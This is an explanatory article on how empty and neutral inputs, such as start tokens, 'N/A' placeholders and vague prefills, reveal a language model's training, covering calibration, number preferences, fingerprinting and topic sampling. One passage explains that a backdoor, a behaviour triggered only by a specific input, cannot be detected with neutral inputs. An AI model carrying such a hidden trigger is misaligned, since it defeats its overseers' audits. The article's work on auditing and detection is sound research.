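# What neutral and empty inputs reveal about how a language model was trained

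## Neutral inputs, and what can be measured on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It can do this for any input, including an empty one, a placeholder such as "N/A" or a paragraph from a random web page. When the input contains little information, the output depends mostly on what the model learned in training. Researchers use such inputs to learn about a model's training when its developer has not published the data, and to look for unintended effects of training.

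A neutral input carries no information about the trait under study, so whether an input is neutral depends on the trait. A paragraph about gardening is neutral in a test of whether a model has learned bad medical advice, but not in a test for an obsession with plants.

### Tokens, layers and logits

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is called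 an activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. To write text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature changes the distribution before each draw. Values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely,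 and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. The same input can therefore lead to very different texts, and any one text is only noisy evidence of the model's probabilities.

At each position, the model can use only the current token and the ones before it, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token and the model's weights. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before all text, and in those models the activation at that position is the same whatever text follows.

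### Pretraining, finetuning and the chat template

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. This produces a model that continues documents. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into finetuning on instructions and answers, finetuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert illustrates the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about Arizona senators, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B,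 a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Finetuning is further training of an existing model. The base model is the model before a given stage of finetuning, and the finetuned model is the same model after it. The base model can be a raw pretrained model, but in much of the research on neutral inputs it is a finished chat model that researchers then train on something extra. Narrow finetuning uses data that all share one subject, format or behaviour, such as thousands of documents about a single cake recipe.

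Chat models also depend on a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns of a conversation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically introduce these tokens only in post-training. The tokens therefore appear in training almost exclusively alongside post-training data. As inputs, they have almost no content but are strongly associated with post-training.

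Templates can also add words, so an empty message sent through a chat interface is seldom an empty input. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces templates that differ in what they add. Qwen2.5's inserts a system message giving the model's name, its maker (Alibaba Cloud) and its role as a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1's inserts a knowledge cutoff and a current date. Qwen3's has no system message but places an empty reasoning block before the answer.

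### The kinds of neutral input

The inputs in common use run from a single token to whole passages. The table lists them by how much they contain.

| Kind of input | Example | What it still conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-sequence token alone | The start marker, followed by nothing | A text is beginning |
| Punctuation | ? | Hints of a sentence type |
| Placeholder | N/A | A field with no entry |
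| Vague prefill | The | English, and probably a noun next |
| Bare chat header | The marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break | A conversation, with a user's message next |
| Random web text | "The library will close at noon on Friday for roof repairs." | A language, a subject and a style |

A model needs at least one token to compute anything, so the nearest thing to an empty input is the beginning-of-sequence token alone. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) prompts the model with only this token and lets it generate text. Sampling from an empty or nearly empty prompt is called unconditional generation.

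Punctuation adds very little. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, use 36 short seed prompts, including "?" and "!". They require each prompt to be topic-neutral (specifying no subject) and open-ended (implying no single correct answer). Other seeds include "Actually," and "This paper discusses". "This paper discusses" names no subject but signals academic writing, so a model that continues it with medicine or economics is partly responding to the conventions of that genre.

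Placeholders come from work on classification, in which a prompt shows the model a few labelled examples and asks it to label a new input. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) calls placeholders such as "N/A" content-free inputs. If "N/A" replaces a film review and the model prefers "positive", the preference cannot come from the review, but it may come from the surrounding examples or from training. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that "N/A" can itself bias the answer on some tasks.

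A vague prefill is a fragment that starts generation without setting a topic. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use "The", "In", "A" and "It", along with the empty string. They reason that after such a fragment the base model spreads its probability over many continuations, so a small change from finetuning can decide what comes next. The same change would have almost no effect after "The capital of France is". *The Randomness Floor* (2026) also counts "The" as neutral, together with random characters, nonsense syllables ("bla mup ziq fon") and explicit requests for random output. It seems doubtful that explicit requests are neutral, since a request sets a task.

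A bare chat header stops just where the user's message would begin, so the model writes that message itself. Barbero and colleagues choose this input because of its link to post-training, which is a reason to use it when looking for post-training data. Brzozowski and colleagues leave the template out because, they argue, a full template pulls the model towards helpful conversation and hides what a later round of finetuning has added. That is a reason to avoid the header when looking for the effect of a later narrow finetune.

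Unlike the other neutral inputs, random web text is full of content. It counts as neutral only because the content is unrelated to the trait and because researchers average over many passages so that no single subject dominates. A model's response to a passage about a library is still mostly about libraries, so methods that use web text run the base model on the same passages and subtract its response.

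### What can be read, and with what access

Researchers can measure the text a model writes on any of these inputs, the probabilities it assigns, and the activations inside it. These measurements require different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including weights, activations and the ability to finetune. It uses "grey-box" for anything in between that gives a limited view of the system's inner workings, whereas Brzozowski and colleagues use the term only for access to output probabilities. Their narrower definition is more useful for neutral inputs.

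| Signal | Least access | Reading from one model | Reading from a comparison with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Black-box | Topics, formats and characters that recur in samples | Change in how often they recur |
| Probabilities | Grey-box | Tokens or labels the model favours | Change in each token's logit |
| Activations | White-box | Directions in the activations that match known traits | Activation offset |

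The levels are nested. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, and anyone with the probabilities can draw text from them. Estimating the probabilities from text can take a very large number of samples. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of the token "cake" after some neutral input from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the finetuned model would have only about a 10% chance of containing that token at that position, so an auditor with only text would most likely notice nothing. An auditor with probabilities could run the original and finetuned models once each and see the tenfold rise, which is an increase of about 2.3 in the token's log-probability.

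Another drawback of black-box access to a commercial model is that a user who submits "?" does not know what the model received, because the provider normally applies the template and perhaps adds a hidden system prompt. Kwon and Zou restrict themselves to open models for this reason. Barbero and colleagues observe that their method does not carry over directly to closed models, because users of those models do not normally control the template.

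A reading from one model reflects everything that happened to it: the web pages, the instruction data, the preference training. A comparison is narrower. Model diffing, the study of what training changed by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, removes whatever the two versions share. For probabilities the calculation is a subtraction. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, define the logit difference for a token v after a context x as

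Δ(v, x) = ℓ_finetuned(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x).

A positive value means that the finetuned model gives the token a higher score than the base model does. The two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their scores refer to the same tokens. The same subtraction works on activations, and its average over unrelated text is the activation offset, the main quantity in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Both calculations require the base model, which researchers can easily obtain if they did the finetuning themselves but often cannot obtain for a commercial model.

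### From a reading to a training history

Suppose a model, given only a start token, writes mathematics in a large share of its samples. Its developer may have trained it heavily on mathematics. But the pretraining data may also have happened to contain many textbooks, or the model may have been trained on the outputs of another model that often wrote mathematics. A low sampling temperature could also have turned a slight tendency toward mathematics into a dominant one. The samples are evidence that the developer trained heavily on mathematics only to the extent that the other explanations would not have produced the same result.

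*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a strict version of this point about a related problem, proving that a developer trained on a particular text. The text's owner has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the text had been absent from the training set. That requires a false positive rate, the probability that the test gives a positive result when the developer did not use the text. Nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a large commercial model, because doing so would mean training the model again without the text. Claims based on neutral inputs are usually less specific ("much mathematics" rather than "this article"), but they also require a false positive rate that outsiders cannot measure.

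Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has a given training history after a reading equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often that history yields the reading divided by how often other histories do. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, 60% of models trained heavily on mathematics give a mathematics-heavy sample and 20% of other models do, so the ratio is 3. Someone who began with even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, while someone who began at 1 to 9, because few developers train that way, should move to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

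Drawing more samples from the same model does not multiply the odds again. A larger sample establishes whether the model favours mathematics, but it gives no information about how often models come to favour mathematics by some other route. A comparison with the base model does, because if the base model shows no such preference, its training cannot fully explain the preference. If this lowers the 20% to 5% and leaves the 60% unchanged, the ratio rises to 12.

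How much an output reveals about training also depends on its content. Many training histories produce a model that tends to write algebra, but very few produce one that reproduces a long passage from a particular document word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept the recovery of such a passage as sound evidence that the model was trained on it, because the chance of a model producing it otherwise is negligible.

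To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers need models whose training histories they know. They often build such models, called model organisms, by training a model to have a known trait. They can then test whether a detection method finds that trait.

The same arithmetic applies when a result shows no sign of a trait. In the hypothetical case, 40% of the mathematics-trained models and 80% of the others give no mathematics-heavy sample, so getting none moves even odds only to 2 to 1 against heavy training on mathematics. For some traits, such a result is even weaker evidence. A backdoor, for example, is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular input, its trigger, is present. If a model with a backdoor and a model without one respond identically to every neutral input, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not move. How much neutral inputs can reveal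 therefore depends on which traits appear without a relevant input.

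## Next-token probabilities after a placeholder or empty input

The quickest way to test a model with a neutral input is to measure its next-token probabilities, which requires a single run and no sampling.

### What the first token reflects

When a model receives only a beginning-of-sequence token, it has no information about which document will follow. In pretraining, it minimises its average error at that point by giving each token a probability equal to how often that token comes next in the training data. If 3% of the training documents opened with "The", a well-trained base model would give "The" a probability of about 3%.

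A model's predictions after the marker depend on how its developers cut up the training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, describes one procedure. The developers trained Gopher on crops of up to 30,720 bytes. Uniformly random crops would almost never have included a document's first token, so the developers let the random starting point fall up to 7,680 bytes before the document and moved any such start to the document's beginning. Under this rule, 10% of crops from a 76,800-byte document start at its beginning, and the rest start partway through. Every crop received a beginning-of-sequence token, so Gopher's predictions after that token mix the openings of documents with text from the middle of long ones.

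Developers also pack several documents into one training sequence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a beginning-of-sequence token precedes each document, but the model can still use the earlier documents in the sequence. A beginning-of-sequence token with nothing before it is then uncommon even in training, and activations at the first position are unusual too. Other developers put only an end-of-text token between documents. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) explains that this can train the model to predict the first token of an unrelated document when it reaches the end-of-text token. In such a model, that token can serve as the nearly empty input.

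Post-training can make the first token of a reply almost certain. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B for a random number and found a probability of 0.99965 that its first token would be the marker that opens a block of reasoning. This result shows that the developer trained the model to reason before it answers, but it reveals nothing else about the model. Ansari had to close the reasoning block in the template to see which numbers the model favoured.

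How common a word is also affects its probability. In *Calibrate Before Use*, GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often a label's name appears on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it, with a coefficient of 0.67.

### Contextual calibration

Researchers first used placeholders to correct preferences like these in 2021, with a method called contextual calibration. They developed it because GPT-3's answers depended heavily on details of the prompt. Reordering the same four labelled film reviews could move its accuracy on new reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

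The method keeps the prompt and its examples, puts "N/A" where the new input would go, and reads the probability of each label. It then divides the label probabilities for every real input by those for "N/A" and picks the label with the highest result:

score(y) = p(y | input, prompt) / p(y | "N/A", prompt).

In the example from *Calibrate Before Use*, the prompt labels "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive. GPT-3 scores "N/A" after this prompt as 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Suppose it scores a real review as 60% Positive and 40% Negative. Dividing these scores by the "N/A" scores gives 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for Negative, or about 48% and 52% after rescaling, so the label changes to Negative. With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

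The full method averages the probabilities from "N/A", the empty string and a mask marker. On a news-classification task with no examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9%.

### Bias from the prompt and bias from training

GPT-3's 61.8% preference for "Positive" may come from the prompt rather than from its training. The last example in the prompt is positive, and GPT-3 tends to repeat the most recent label. After three positive examples and then a negative one, a smaller version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Swapping the two film examples would test this. If GPT-3 then favoured "Negative", the preference came from the prompt.

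Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, divide label bias by its source. Vanilla label bias is a preference for the label word itself, whatever the context. Context-label bias comes from the prompt's template and examples. Domain-label bias comes from the subject matter of the inputs. For example, the vocabulary of medical notes may push a model towards "sick" over "healthy" because that vocabulary appeared alongside "sick" in pretraining.

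Removing the examples gives a rough estimate of how much they contribute. If "N/A" scored 55% Positive with the same template but no examples, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would fall from 0.48 (at 61.8%) to 0.20. The examples would then add 0.28, and the remaining 0.20 would come from training and the template together. Repeating the measurement with other templates would show how much of that 0.20 depends on the template's wording.

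Label preferences seem to depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) calculated label corrections for 12 open models and applied each correction outside the setting that produced it. If label bias were mainly a fixed result of training, a correction from one prompt format should work for the same model in another format. The correction kept at least 80% of its original improvement in both accuracy and bias in only 65 of 624 cases. That criterion is demanding, but accuracy also showed no average gain across all 624 cases. A label preference measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about training.

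### Why placeholders are not neutral

"N/A" has its own associations. Fei and colleagues found that using "N/A" to correct the open model GPT-J on sentiment tasks pushed its predictions towards the positive label. Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities would do this if the model gave the negative label a higher probability than the positive one after "N/A". A single random English word worked better than "N/A" on average across their datasets.

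*Calibrate Before Use* also compared placeholders. The table shows GPT-3's percentage accuracy on film reviews with one example in the prompt and on news topics with no examples.

| Placeholder | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| the | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| N/A | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| abc | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| A string of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| the man. | 79.4 | 62.0 |

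All the placeholders help, but "abc" scores 3 points higher than "N/A" on films and 7 points lower on news. If placeholders measured a single underlying preference, their ranking should not depend so much on the task.

Tasks with two inputs cause a different problem. In one such task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. *Batch Calibration* reports that when both inputs are "N/A", Google's PaLM 2 leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does answer the question, probably because the two inputs are identical. The correction then penalises that label on every real pair.

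Fei and colleagues replace the placeholder with random words from the task's own texts, a method they call domain-context calibration. They draw as many words as an average input contains and record the model's label probabilities. They repeat this 20 times, average the probabilities, and divide later predictions by that average. In a test on tweets labelled for hate speech, GPT-J showed no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. Across 24 datasets, the method improved average performance by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

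The 0.95 is a bias to remove when classifying, but it also shows how training shaped GPT-J, which associates the vocabulary of those tweets with the word "hate". The words are not a neutral input for that trait, though, because they come from the subject under study.

Random words also fail on paired inputs, according to *Batch Calibration*, possibly because the model finds accidental relations between the two strings. Instead of using a placeholder, the paper's own method averages each label's log-probability over a batch of real inputs and subtracts that average from each prediction. If the batch is unbalanced, this also removes some of the signal. For example, when three quarters of the reviews really are positive, part of the higher average for "positive" is correct. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by averaging over about 100 questions chosen so that each answer is correct equally often,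 which requires knowing the answers.

### Calibration on recent models

Newer models still have label biases, but "N/A" now corrects them less reliably. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this correction, contextual calibration, on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised the base model's accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points on yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-choice exam questions. Batch calibration changed accuracy on the exam questions by less than one point. On the social science questions, the base model had used the four letters almost equally often, so contextual calibration had little bias to correct and introduced a large one, probably because the model favours a different letter when there is no question. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points.

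Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, studied labels that form a scale. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate film reviews from 1 to 5, then reversed the meanings of the numbers and asked again. Between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings changed, depending on the model. On Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration raised the share of changed ratings by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. On these tasks, then, the response to a placeholder was a poor estimate even of the model's bias on real inputs, which is easier to estimate than its training history.

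### Default number choices

Asking for a random number is another way to measure what a model does when the prompt favours no particular answer. The request sets a task but gives no reason to prefer 17 to 18.

Chat models asked to pick a number give some numbers far more often than others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. The most common answers from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Models also have default answers for other arbitrary choices, such as the names of invented characters.

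Different models' answers are more alike when the range is small. All six models in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) favoured 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, which the paper attributes to training data. People also tend to choose 7. In psychology studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose it. Models could have picked up this preference from text written by people, but that doesn't as easily explain why the model that favoured 42 also chose 7 in 97% of requests.

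To find out which stage of training produces the favourites, Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instead of sampling, Ansari calculated the probability of each number exactly, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the probability of "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17". The distance from a uniform choice among N numbers is

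TV = ½ Σ |p(n) − 1/N|,

which is 0 when all numbers are equally likely and close to 1 when the model always gives the same one.

For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance rose after tuning in all 15 pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model put almost all of its probability on 17. Tuning also made round numbers less likely. In the range 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely, and the typical tuned model gave them almost none.

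The most likely number itself was unpredictable. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B it was 17, with a probability of 0.178, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 a probability near zero. From base to tuned version, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. A chat model's most likely number is therefore weak evidence about its base model, and nobody has traced such a preference to particular training data.

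The comparison is weaker because the base and tuned models received different prompts. The base models' prompt contained two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned models' prompt contained a chat template and a reply that began "Answer: ". This may account for some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain a change as large as Gemma's.

Without the base model, the distance from uniform is also hard to interpret. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.498, while the tuned version of another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, scores only 0.260, so a score of 0.4 would not show whether a model had been instruction-tuned. Near-total avoidance of multiples of 10 would be better evidence of tuning, since the typical base model barely avoids them.

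### Identifying a model from one token

The answers a model gives most often are more useful for telling models apart. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 commercially available models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip, in four languages. Most models answered each request 30 times, and the survey cost about $34. Each model's answer frequencies form its fingerprint.

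Bruckner compared fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. On a single request, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.075, while answers from two different models typically differed by 0.489. Using the full set of requests to test whether a service runs the model it advertises gave an error rate of 7.3%, at the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common.

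Fingerprints also carry some information about ancestry. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour identified the correct family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Cogito v2.1, built from a DeepSeek V3 base model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite signs of ancestry. A fingerprint far from the Llama family is therefore weak evidence that a model does not descend from Llama.

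A very close match is stronger evidence. Writer, a company that sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, had an endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model) whose fingerprint was 0.141 away from that of an open Qwen model. That is almost the same as the typical difference between two halves of one model's answers, which is 0.140 over the full set of requests. The match suggests the same model or a very close relative, but it does not show what either was trained on. According to Bruckner, a fingerprint combines the effects of the tokenizer, word frequencies in pretraining, post-training and the software that runs the model, and the measurement does not separate them. The software alone has a visible effect, since the same model served by two companies typically differed by 0.227, about half the distance between different models.

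### Detecting that a model has changed

Comparing a model with its own earlier answers removes most of these complications. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" to a model and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. Identical requests return slightly different values, partly because servers process requests in groups of varying size. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over several requests and take the mean absolute difference between an earlier and a later set:

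S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(v) − ā₂(v)|, with the sum running over the n tokens seen in either set.

They then shuffle the requests between the two sets many times. If S is larger than almost all the values from shuffled sets, the model has probably changed.

In tests on five open models, this test detected a single step of finetuning on one conversation between a user and GPT-4. The conversation had nothing to do with the letter "x", so even very slight training can shift a model's response to an unrelated input. The shift does not reveal the subject of the training, and the test measures something closer to the size of a change than to its content. It also detects random noise added to the weights without any training, and it is less sensitive to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, apparently because LoRA changes the model much less per step.

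Researchers checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier ones. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the tokenizer changed rather than the model.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return log-probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use inputs after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by δ and the temperature is T, the first token wins with probability

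p = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T)).

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for the highest logit are each sampled 50% of the time. If finetuning raises the first token's logit by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%, a change visible in a handful of answers. If the first token had already been ahead by 1, it would have been sampled practically every time before and after finetuning.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

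Border inputs tend to be the same when two companies serve the same model, but different models share hardly more of them than expected by chance. Because border inputs depend on a model's exact weights, they can show that a provider has replaced a model, but they don't show anything about how the new one was trained.

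## Text generated from empty and near-empty prompts

The first token a model generates rarely reveals much about its training data, but several hundred tokens can show a subject, a format and occasionally a passage the model has memorised.

### Sampling with no prompt

In unconditional generation, the software starts from a beginning-of-sequence token alone and draws one token at a time until the text ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

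p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | start) × p(x₂ | start, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | start, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In pure sampling, the software draws from the model's probabilities without altering them, so each text appears as often as the model's distribution implies. For a perfectly trained base model, these frequencies would match the training data. If 5% of the training documents were computer code, about 5% of the samples would be code.

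Many studies alter the probabilities before sampling each token. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates temperature using a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table adds top-p to the same example.

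| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 0% |

The first two tokens together have a probability of 83.9%, so top-p 0.9 also keeps the third and removes the fourth.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because pure sampling made GPT-2 Large's text incoherent and low temperatures made it repetitive. Pure sampling caused incoherence by drawing too often from the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely.

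Truncation makes samples more readable but less representative. Suppose top-p removes 5% of the probability at each step. Only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the 100-token texts the model would write under pure sampling could still appear. If the opening words of a rare subject are among the removed tokens, that subject may never appear, however many samples researchers draw.

Pure sampling does not recover the full variety of the training data either. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three model families with public training data the first few tokens of training passages and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. They measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For the OLMo family, this number was 339 in the training data, 297 under pure sampling, 287 under top-p and 219 when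 the model always chose the most likely token. About four fifths of the shortfall under top-p was already present under pure sampling. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the size of the gap may not carry over to whole documents.

### Topics in 256,000 samples

Kwon and Zou sampled text from 16 open, post-trained models in four families (OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). They used 36 seed prompts, six in each of six styles: conversational openers ("Actually,"), reasoning phrases ("Let's think step by step."), statements ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), academic openers ("This paper discusses") and bare punctuation.

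For each sample, the software picked a prompt at random, passed it to the model without a chat template and sampled up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Each model produced 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000. Kwon and Zou cut off repetitive text and had GPT-OSS-120B assign each sample a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology. They excluded the 3.8% of samples for which categorization failed or returned "unknown".

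The samples included at least 50 in each of 123 subject categories, but the model families differed considerably. GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. Qwen produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming samples rated advanced or expert |
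|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B labelled the samples and was also one of the models studied, so Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 samples. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Claude on 75% of them and with Gemini on 72%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring fields, such as medicine and biology. All three labellers classed more than half of GPT-OSS's output as programming or mathematics, so that result does not depend on the labeller. Small shares, such as DeepSeek's 4.6% for religion, are less certain.

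The difficulty ratings in the last column come from Claude, which sorted 31,732 programming and mathematics samples into four levels. GPT-OSS wrote mostly about algorithms and number theory, while Llama and Qwen wrote more about Python and basic algebra. The rating instructions put all competition and interview problems in the top level, so GPT-OSS's high score may partly reflect how often it writes such problems rather than how hard they are. When Gemini repeated the ratings, the differences between families were smaller, but GPT-OSS still wrote the most advanced material.

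Adding a chat template removes most of this variety. When given "Let's think step by step." inside a template, the models often replied by briefly asking for clarification, such as what the user would like to think through. In a separate test, Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also wrote about mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

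### Explaining the topic shares

Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its developer trained it on many of them. The training mixtures of these models are not public, so this is a hypothesis.

One piece of evidence for it comes from *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, in which Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sampled from the base model Qwen2-72B using only a start token. One sample they print is a multiple-choice exam about the price of cinema tickets. The model had no seed prompt to suggest an exam and no post-training to teach it the format, so exam questions were probably already in the pretraining data. This is a single sample, chosen as an illustration, from an older model than those in Kwon and Zou's study.

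The GPT-OSS result is harder to attribute to one stage of training. OpenAI describes the pretraining data as text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", which fits the topic shares but gives no proportions. Post-training could produce the same result. One sample reads like a reasoning model's work on a problem, with an attempt to recall a computing olympiad question and a discussion of several algorithms for it. Such text could come from pretraining on competition websites or from reinforcement learning on competition problems.

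Sampling from the original base model, or subtracting its scores during generation, would help separate the two. The nearest substitute is gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat reports that the researcher Jack Morris made it by reworking the released model to remove its reasoning behaviour. Because he started from the post-trained model, samples from gpt-oss-20b-base may still show effects of post-training.

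### Checks against known training data

For models with published training data, researchers can compare the samples with the data. Liu and colleagues drew 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each of 92 base models, using a start token and pure sampling. They used a language model to sort the samples into web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. For models trained on three open corpora, they correlated each category's share of the samples with its share of the training data.

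| Category | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web text | 0.917 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic writing | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |

These correlations show that models trained on more web text tend to write more of it, but a model with 30% code in its samples could still have had a different share of code in its training data. With only three corpora, many of the models share a mixture, so there are fewer independent cases than models.

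The low figure for books may be due to their length. Developers usually report a mixture in tokens, while researchers count samples. If books supply 10% of a corpus's tokens, web pages supply the rest, and a book is 100 times as long as a page, only about 0.1% of the documents are books. If every document follows a start token, a perfect model would begin a book in about 0.1% of its samples. The share would be higher if the developer instead cut books into many separate sequences, as DeepMind did for Gopher.

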